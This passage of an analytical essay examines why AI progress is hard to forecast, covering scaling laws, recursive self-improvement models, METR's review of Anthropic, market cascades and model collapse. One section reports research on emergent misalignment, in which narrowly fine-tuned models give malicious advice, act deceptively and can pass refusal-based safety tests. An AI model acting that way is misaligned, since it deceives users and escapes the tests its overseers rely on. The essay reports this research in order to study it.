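Forecasting is harder before training begins, when a developer has only a plan for the model's size, data and compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined results on 46 tasks and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them, or 39%. Some of the other tasks showed breakthroughs, while on others scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. Small details also mattered. The CommonsenseQA benchmark produced a smooth curve in one group's experiments and an irregular one in another's, with differences between the two that included fewer answer choices per question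 in the second.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) seems to contradict this, because in its experiments models of different sizes and training settings all fell on one curve linking average error to ability. But it averaged accuracy over five benchmarks, which smooths out the irregularities of single tasks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a related finding, that models with the same average error have the same abilities if they trained on the same data, "even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance". So a developer may know that two models will be equally good at chemistry without knowing how good either will be. Reinforcement learning weakens even this link between error and ability, as the high scores of OpenAI's o1 and o3 show.

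*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high the best finished models score for a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers drew a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the curves give 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The researchers fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. The curves held up well on four benchmarks, but newer models kept beating the curve on the mathematics test. Each check looked only about three months ahead, so the results are weak evidence about longer forecasts. Still, they suggest that the best scores for a given amount of compute are predictable until somebody finds a better way to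 train.

### Who was surprised

OpenAI's o3 was a surprise of this kind. Terence Tao had expected the FrontierMath problems to "resist AIs for several years at least" (quoted by Kolt and colleagues). Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, and a month later o3 scored 25.2%, up from 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, called this "far better than our team expected so soon after release" (Pillay, 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*).

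OpenAI's researchers could watch o3 improve during training, and they knew how much compute they were letting it use on each problem. Tao and Sevilla did not work at OpenAI and lacked this information, so their surprise doesn't show that the result was unpredictable.

The test also made the jump look larger. About a quarter of the problems were at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half needed graduate training, and the hardest quarter came from the frontier of research. A model could therefore score 25% without solving any research problems. When every model scores about 2%, the test gives hardly any information about how close they are to doing better. On the broader Epoch Capabilities Index, the o3 that OpenAI later released was only 4.5 points above o1, or three to four months of progress at the rate of the time. A forecaster could have been right about o3's general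 ability and badly wrong about its score on FrontierMath.

Developers have been wrong about their own models too. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a benchmark about the meanings of words in context. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google later scored above chance with PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3 but was trained with about eight times as much compute. Wei and colleagues use this example to show that increasing scale can solve problems that experts think require a new idea.

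Sometimes new behaviour surprises developers because they never asked what a system could do, rather than because they forecast badly. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, which players found they could get to talk about anything with the right inputs. The game had GPT-3's full range of abilities from the start, although it seemed to have only one use, and nobody could test every input beforehand.

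In 2025 Betley and colleagues took language models that had finished their main training and trained them a little more on examples of insecure code. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in settings that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers now call this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" has another meaning here, since the change came from the training data and not from the model's size.

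*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later research on the effect, which first looked like a freak result but has turned out to be fairly regular. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports produces it, just as training on insecure code does. It occurs in several families of models, and one very small adjustment to the weights can be enough to cause it. The changed models can still refuse direct harmful requests, so a safety test made up of such requests could miss the problem.

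Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave more broadly, may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven, with some questions drawing much worse answers than others. They also gave the models these questions before the narrow training and recorded the activity inside the network. From the recordings, they could predict to some extent how misaligned the answers to each question would be after the training.

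Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues knew which behaviour to look for and which questions brought it out, so their result is much weaker than predicting emergent misalignment before anyone had seen it. The experiments with seeds show that some outcomes are uncertain even for a developer who knows a model's size, data and settings, although a network's internal state can determine the outcome partway through training. No experiment has yet shown that a dangerous ability would remain hidden from a developer who examined the model throughout training with the right measurement. But a developer who has never thought of a behaviour has no reason to choose that measurement. Someone who had tested Betley's models only on programming would have found insecure code like that in the training examples, and would have had no reason to ask the models about anything else.

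## What happens to forecasts when AI speeds up AI research

A trend line makes a good forecast as long as the causes of the trend stay about equally strong. For most of AI's history, the main cause of progress was the work of people, and laboratories hired them at a rate that depended little on how good the latest model was. Now the models do some of the work. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, then the pace of progress depends on how good the models already are.

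Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Some apply the term to any technology that helps to improve itself, which would cover almost everything people have invented, while others keep it for AI that designs its successor with no human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks instead whether progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped hiring and stopped buying chips, in which case the acceleration is self-sustaining. Even if machines did all the research, progress could slow down if each improvement were enough harder to find than the one before. The statistician I. J. Good therefore overstated the case in 1965 when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

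### More researchers against harder problems

Much of the debate uses a simple growth model, which Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and others adapted from the economics of innovation:

A = R<sup>r</sup>

A is software efficiency, the amount of AI ability developers get from a given amount of computing. R is all the research effort that has gone into software so far. The exponent r, the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles each time R doubles.

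Suppose that AI does all the research and nobody adds any chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the amount of research done each month doubles too. But the next doubling of A takes more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2<sup>1/r</sup>. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the time each doubling takes, compared with the one before:

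2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2 = 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>

When r is 1 the two effects cancel and every doubling takes equally long. When r is 1.2 each doubling takes about 89% as long as the last, and when r is 0.8 it takes about 119% as long. Here is how many months a series of doublings takes if the first one takes six months:

| Doublings of software efficiency | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
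| 2 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| 5 | 44 | 30 | 24 |
| 10 | 148 | 60 | 38 |
| 20 | 983 | 120 | 50 |

After about a year the three cases are only two months apart, too close for anyone to distinguish using benchmark scores. But ten doublings take just over three years in one case and more than twelve in another. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about r can therefore be accurate for a year or two and later be off by a decade.

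Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points whenever software efficiency or training compute grows by a factor of e (2.718). That is about 4.5 points per doubling, so ten doublings would add about 45 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

The model also gives an absurd result if r stays at 1.2, because doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r has to fall at some point as researchers use up the available improvements. The model doesn't predict when. If r starts at 1.2, it could drop below 1 after three doublings or after fifteen. These outcomes are very different, but both are consistent with the data we have today.

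### Estimating the returns

When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is just one growth rate divided by the other. Cunningham and colleagues take an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year, so efficiency triples. Research effort seems to have about tripled each year as well, since staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Therefore

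r ≈ ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1

This is an awkward result, because 1 is exactly the value that separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down. It is also fragile. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of how fast software improves, and the same division gives a different r for each:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
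| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.8 |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 2.1 |

Some of the spread arises because the first two figures leave out reinforcement learning. Research effort is also uncertain, because no company publishes how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and the share spent on AI researchers has been changing very fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, an r of 1 is too high unless software is also improving much faster.

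Other industries give some reason to expect a low value. From farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more researchers to keep progress steady. Studies of software, including one by Eth and Davidson, also found that its past progress would not have sustained itself without help from AI. But AI research is young and may have more easy improvements left.

Research is also only partly automated, so effort does not yet double whenever software does. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much one extra ECI point adds to research effort and by how many points a given gain in software brings. Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1. If r is 1 and each e-fold gain in software brings 6.5 points, one more ECI point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, for this to happen.

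Nobody has measured this directly, but a rough estimate is possible. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, researchers could not show that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The loop would then have a little over half the strength it needs, and r would have to be about 1.8 to compensate.

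Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop weaker still. But the average over 16 points may understate the value of the most recent ones. They expect that most of the gain came from the last few points, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, each new point is now worth more than 9%. They conclude that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining but might become so in the near future. So little is known about the three quantities that a stronger conclusion seems hard to justify.

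### When chips run short

AI research consists mostly of running experiments, which require chips, but the simple model assumes that having enough AI researchers is sufficient. In 2024, by one estimate, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. Suppose that a typical project takes a week of thinking and programming and then a week of waiting for results. An AI that did the first week's work in a second would double the speed of research, and improving the AI further would not make research any faster.

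Economists frame this as a question of whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If a laboratory can get the same result from fewer experiments by thinking harder about each one, cheap AI labour can stand in for scarce chips, and the loop keeps going. If every idea needs its own large experiment, the extra AI researchers have to wait for chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which is closer to the truth from how laboratories changed their mix of staff and chips as prices changed, but their results were inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill, in an essay for Epoch AI, say that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve it. For example, a company could give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and see which made more progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much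 cheaper option of asking managers how much more they would get done with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

One reply to the compute argument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. This holds if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they have to test ideas at the scale of the largest models, and those models keep growing, the number of useful experiments may not rise.

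There is some evidence that size matters. The estimates of software progress in pretraining were 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier ones, so many of the new methods seem to pay off only at large scale. In the extreme case, capability would follow

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only while A is smaller than T. After that, a company with a brilliant new method and no new chips gets nothing from it. But the same evidence fits a second explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they knew that large models were coming, and they would look for different methods if the supply of chips stopped growing. Nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

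Besides chips, training data might be a bottleneck, especially if, as the researcher Beren Millidge argues, most algorithmic progress has really been progress in data. Politics might be another, since local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and that AI can improve the first but not the second. Making the first step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts the cost by 50%. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. It is a problem for forecasters because, while it lasts, it looks just like the start of an explosion.

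The abilities that AI improves fastest will probably be those where a computer can check the answer, such as making a program run faster. So a self-sustaining acceleration could happen in coding and mathematics while vaguer abilities, such as judging which research question is worth asking, improve at the old rate. The acceleration could also spread to those vaguer abilities if a system good only at optimising programs found a much more efficient way for models to learn.

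### Speed and self-amplification

It is tempting to look for the loop by checking whether progress has sped up. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives a good reason to be careful. Burtsev defines a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

reproduction number = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing and training and reaches the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of models to the next, and below 1 they die away.

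This formula doesn't include money or headcount, so a company that doubles its research budget may make progress faster without changing whether its improvements are self-sustaining. The number can also pass 1 while its effects are still too small to notice. Finding out whether a loop is running requires measuring a, χ and σ over several generations of models, because the slope of a benchmark chart alone isn't enough.

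The formula also implies a limit on how fast a loop could grow. An improvement helps research only once it is part of a model researchers can use, and building that model takes time. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a new model takes six months, the effect of an improvement can't double faster than about every ten months, however many AI researchers there are. To go faster, a company would have to shorten the development cycle.

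Burtsev's most worrying result is that several companies can amplify their improvements together even when none can do so alone. Suppose two companies each have an improvement loop with a strength of 0.6, below the threshold of 1 needed for self-amplification. If each also gains 0.5 from the other's published papers, shared software and departing staff, the pair has a combined strength of 1.1. Someone who inspected each company separately would find nothing self-amplifying. People who call AI a complex adaptive system tend to predict this kind of result, and here it follows from simple arithmetic.

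Revenue creates another feedback loop, since better models earn more and the earnings buy chips. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. This could have happened without either company's growth speeding up.

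### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is inside the AI companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside look at it so far. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined the company's records to learn whether its progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and what might stop it. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents, and they held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it thought too sensitive.

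The main finding is that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI became 1.9 times as fast (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate has risen as it has come to include more models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 times, in the technical document for Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it counts new models the company hasn't released. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The unreleased models may be why the public ECI record sped up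 by less.

METR thinks about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, although the number is very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI's role in late 2025 is less clear, because other causes probably played a large part then. Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research as an assistant and that models contribute little entirely on their own, though there are signs that this will change soon.

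Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, which seems right because people answered quickly, and faster individual work doesn't speed up the company's progress by the same factor.

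METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This finding matters most for forecasts, because scarce chips are the main reason to expect AI's acceleration of AI research to fade. But it is also one of the weakest, since METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and says it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic then removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, a decision that *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* criticizes.

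Anthropic made heavy cuts throughout METR's report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, METR could state its conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had removed material, but it could not publish that material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is a real one for anyone who fears a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, but the public still has to take METR's word for a great deal.

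METR's finding of an acceleration deserves some weight, partly because its staff had thought a clear one would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration if the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, if improvements unrelated to AI contributed more than it thought, or if Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. A slow baseline would make later progress look fast even if the company's methods had not changed. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models were becoming.

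### Two meanings of "twice as fast"

In August, Anthropic's own Risk Report made a milder claim. The company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was yet going twice as fast as it would without AI. Eleven weeks later, METR's figure was close to two. The two figures measure different things, so the gap does not necessarily mean that one was wrong or that a great deal had happened since August.

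Anthropic compared its research with the same research done at the same time without AI. METR compared the growth of an index now with its growth a year or more earlier. Some of the change since then has nothing to do with AI's help, so METR's ratio can easily be larger than Anthropic's.

METR's numbers allow a rough conversion. The index is growing 1.9 times as fast as before, so the extra growth is 0.9 of the old rate. If 80% of that comes from AI, AI accounts for 0.72, and without it the index would be growing 1.18 times as fast as before. The speed-up from AI, in Anthropic's sense, is then

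1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

which is less than two. So METR's main figure doesn't contradict the August estimate. However, METR reviewed both the public Risk Report and a private version, and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. METR had also criticised Anthropic's February report, whose conclusion about automated research it thought the evidence did not adequately support. It objected to the small sample and the wording of the staff survey, among other things.

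A similar conversion explains how staff can feel 12 times as productive while their company moves less than twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if staff really did everything four times as fast, AI progress would speed up only about 1.75 times, because they would have no more chips. That fits a rule in which progress grows with the 0.4 power of labour, and under that rule even a true 12-fold gain would speed up progress only 2.7 times. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual researchers, though the progress of the whole company would rise by less.

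### Research without human help

AI assistance can speed up research a lot, but people's time still limits it. If AI did 60% of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 40%, research would go 2.5 times as fast and then stop accelerating. The growth model predicts explosive growth only if AI can do nearly all of the research, including coming up with the ideas.

Tests of how close models are to doing AI research give mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues note that, in AI companies' own reports, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. These scores are hard to place on a common scale. Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found from four attempts at autonomous research that AI was weak both at judging what to do and at doing it.

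AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. In each, agents did all the engineering on an unpublished research question, but the researchers who had set the question rejected the result. Agents have become very good at the narrow, checkable tasks in benchmarks, but the hard part of research is often deciding what to try and noticing that a promising result is wrong.

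This doesn't refute METR, because a company can double its pace with assistants that have no good ideas if its human researchers already have more ideas than they have time to test. The evidence on ideas is also mixed. Anthropic compared its staff's research decisions with Claude's, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Choosing a sensible next step in someone else's project is easier than carrying an open-ended project through to a sound result, so both findings can be true.

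Two case studies are also a small sample, and Anthropic's acceleration depends partly on models that it hasn't released. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Once every new model passes a test, the test can't show whether the next one will be able to do something new. A better gauge may be Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks that AI researchers do, grouped in six categories and each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI can automate it. Forecasters could extend the trend in these ratings.

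### Forecasts that have to include the loop

Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated differ by about five years, even among people who know the same evidence. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Kwa's simple eight-parameter model predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Todd extends a trend, while Kwa models what has to happen along the way, so it isn't surprising that Todd's date is earlier.

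In August 2025, well before METR's visit, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* surveyed forecasters on the chance of a threefold acceleration by 2029. Experts put it at 20%, and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 8%. The question concerned "effective compute", which combines chips and software, so Anthropic's 1.9 on a benchmark index isn't directly comparable. But a rise to 1.9 within about a year, at one company, should raise both probabilities.

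To see how much the loop should change an ordinary forecast, we can measure future progress at Anthropic in years of its old pace, and compare what happens if the pace falls back to the old rate, stays where METR found it, or doubles each year from there. The doubling is only an illustration of a strong loop.

| Years ahead | Old pace returns | Pace stays at 1.9 (range for 1.5 to 2.8) | Pace doubles every year |
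|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.8 (3.0 to 5.6) | 5.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.7 (4.5 to 8.4) | 13.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.5 (7.5 to 14) | 59 |

For forecasts up to about two years ahead, uncertainty about how fast Anthropic is moving today matters about as much as uncertainty about whether the feedback loop will take hold. Beyond that, the loop matters far more. A forecast of 59 years of progress in five is not credible, because chips, data or the time it takes to train a model would very probably slow progress first. But ruling out the last column requires saying which of these limits will bind, and when. METR looked for such a limit in the coming 12 months and found none.

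Farmer and Lafond's formula for the error of a trend forecast doesn't help much when AI speeds up AI research, because it treats each year's shocks as independent of how advanced the technology already is. With this feedback loop, a good year makes the next year faster, so errors compound, mostly upwards when r is above 1. When r is below 1, the loop damps the errors and the trend line becomes reliable again. Available estimates of r run from 0.4 to 2.1, so the forecast interval for 2031 should be very wide on the high side, while the one for late 2027 need not be much wider than it was before.

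## How interaction among AI systems, people and markets limits prediction

A neural network has no obvious agents of the kind Holland's definition requires, but a market where programs trade with people and with each other has many, and so does a website where AI agents answer one another's posts. If adaptation makes AI's course unpredictable, the effect should be strongest in places like these, and researchers have measured some of it.

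### How one failure leads to others

Suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. A trading program that places a bad order, for example, may provoke bad orders from the programs that react to it. One initial failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on, so the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

This holds as long as R is below 1. At 1 or above, the expected total has no limit. R is the same kind of number as Burtsev's reproduction number for AI improvements, but it counts failures. The table shows the expected total and how much it changes if the estimate of R is wrong by 0.005.

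| R | Expected total | Total if R is 0.005 lower or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.98 to 2.02 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.5 to 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 67 to 200 |

Forecasting the harm doesn't require a precise value of R when R is 0.5, but when R is close to 1, a tiny error in it makes the forecast nearly worthless.

Estimating R precisely also takes many failures. Suppose the true value is 0.9, each failure triggers others independently, and an investigator counts how many further failures each of 100 failures caused. The estimate will typically be off by about 0.1, so the investigator can't tell an R of 0.8, which means five failures in total, from an R of 1, which means an unlimited number. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 would take about 9,000 failures.

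Even someone who knew R, the average number of further failures each failure causes, could not predict the size of the next cascade. With an R of 0.99, cascades average 100 failures, but 37% of initial failures cause no others, and the standard deviation is about 1,000. Most cascades are small and a few are very large, so a long run of small ones is weak evidence that the system is safe.

### The Flash Crash

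On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. That afternoon a large investor set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of big American companies. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time", according to regulators quoted in Mother Jones (2010). So when other traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them, volume went up and the program sold faster.

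The same investor had once needed more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using both people and programs that took the price into account. This time the sale took about 20 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the regulators, adds that traders who exploit price differences between markets then moved to other venues, and the disruption was widespread within minutes.

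No program clearly malfunctioned, and the selling program followed its instructions. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found from records of individual trades that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found these traders did not cause the crash but did make it worse.

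Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, tried to measure R in this market. Their R counts price changes instead of failures, and is the average number of further price changes that each one directly triggers. It averaged about 0.3 in the late 1990s and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, after trading programs had spread. On the day of the crash it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95, which means that a price change caused by outside news set off a chain of about 20 changes on average (including itself), up from 3.6. Nine days earlier, prices had dropped in a similar way after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, but R had hardly changed. R therefore seemed to distinguish a market's reaction to news from its reaction to its own price changes.

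R was already abnormally high at about 14:30, some 15 minutes before the worst moment of the crash, so Filimonov and Sornette hoped it could warn of crashes. But about one ordinary reading in twenty is also above their threshold for "abnormally high", so a regulator who acted on every such reading would mostly be responding to false alarms.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found instead that R in the same market had been close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. They thought Filimonov and Sornette had missed slow reactions by looking at windows of 30 minutes or less. When they applied the earlier method to artificial data with an R of exactly 1, it wrongly gave an R that started well below 1 and rose over the years. The usual method can also overestimate R. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*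 (2013) shows that if the rate of outside news shifts during the period, the method can give an R near 1 when the true value is 0.

For 1998, then, an outside shock led to about 1.4 price changes by one estimate and a practically unlimited number by the other. Filimonov and Sornette had data on 24 million price changes. Nobody has a comparable record of failures among AI systems, so any figure for the expected size of an AI cascade is close to a guess. There is some reason to fear that R will be high, because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, a few models may come to make the decisions for a vast number of agents that look independent, and these agents could all react to the same signal in the same way.

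### How much of success anyone can predict

Forecasters can't rerun the history of AI to see what else might have happened, but sociologists did the equivalent with pop songs. In the MusicLab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, about 14,000 people visited a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

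The worlds produced different hits. The best songs, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up almost anywhere. One middling song came first in one world and 40th in another. When the experimenters made the counts more prominent, success became more unequal and less predictable. Knowing more about the songs would not have helped a forecaster much, because the songs were the same in every world.

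Martin, Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2016) looked for a similar limit on Twitter in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. Using 852 million posts that contained links, they tried to predict how often people would repost each one from what was known before it went out. Their best model explained 42% of the variation, or 48% for the posts with the fullest data. How well the user's earlier posts had done was nearly as useful a predictor as all the other information combined. Facts about the content explained less than 5% of the variation.

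A better model might predict more accurately, so Martin and colleagues also simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users, where they knew all the conditions. R is the average number of people each sharer passes a post on to. If every post had the same R, a perfect forecaster could explain 93% of the variation in how far posts spread. If R differed between posts by just 15%, that maximum fell to 60%, even though the forecaster still knew each post's R exactly. This is probably because some posts then get a high R, and their cascades are the largest and most erratic. Errors in estimating R lowered the maximum further.

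These limits apply to individual posts. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier study whose model explained only about a third of the variation between posts, yet its predictions were almost exactly right on average. If AI products spread the way songs and posts do, forecasters should be able to predict how many people will use AI assistants more accurately than whose assistants they will use.

Prediction also gets easier once something has begun to spread. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, 2014) showed that it was possible to predict fairly well whether a photo already being shared on Facebook would keep spreading, and that the forecasts improved as shares accumulated. Martin and colleagues call this "peeking" and set it aside because it doesn't tell anyone how to make a hit. Such forecasts could still help someone trying to stop a disaster, provided there is time to act on them. Regulators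 had only a quarter of an hour during the Flash Crash, much less than the days over which a photo may spread.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also alter its own subject. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this problem performative prediction in 2020. Suppose, as in Kolt and colleagues' example, that the price a house sells for depends partly on an algorithm's published estimate:

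price = a + b × estimate

Here a is the part of the price that doesn't depend on the estimate, and b is how strongly buyers and sellers follow the estimate. If a is £150,000 and b is 0.5, an estimate of £200,000 leads to a sale at £250,000. If the company retrains its algorithm on that sale and publishes £250,000, a similar house sells for £275,000. The estimates climb towards £300,000, where the estimate and the price are equal.

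That resting point is a/(1 − b), which has the same form as the cascade total, so it too changes greatly with small changes in b when b is close to 1. If b is above 1, the estimates never settle. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the world responds weakly enough to the predictions.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for the effect of the forecast. A company that knew b, for example, could publish £300,000 straight away and be right. But the estimate would be accurate partly because the company had published it, and its accuracy would not show that it had helped buyers.

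When b is negative, publishing a forecast makes it less likely to come true. A traffic app that reports a clear road may draw enough drivers to fill it. A warning about dangerous AI may lead to precautions that prevent the danger, and critics will then say the warning was wrong. Forecasts of rapid AI progress probably have the opposite effect, because they attract investors whose money buys more chips. Nobody has measured b for either kind of forecast, so the size of the effect is unclear.

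### Models that learn from models

People who worry about feedback loops in AI often mention model collapse. Language models learn from text on the internet, and more and more of that text comes from language models. To test where this might lead, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on human text, had it write new text, trained the next model only on that, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, because a model mostly produces what is common. The ninth-generation model responded to a passage about the building of medieval churches with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

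The experiment replaced all the earlier training data with model output at each step, which developers are unlikely to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the original text and added each generation's output to it, and their models did not collapse.

Simple arithmetic explains the difference. Suppose that a model is trying to learn one number, and each generation adds an independent random error with a variance of 1. If every model learns only from the one before, the errors pile up, and after ten generations the variance is 10. If every model learns from all the data so far in equal shares, the error that arrives in generation n counts for only 1/n of the total and adds 1/n² to the variance:

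1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

After ten generations this comes to 1.55, and it never exceeds 1.65. Hammond and colleagues mention both lines of work and think the fear of collapse may be overblown.

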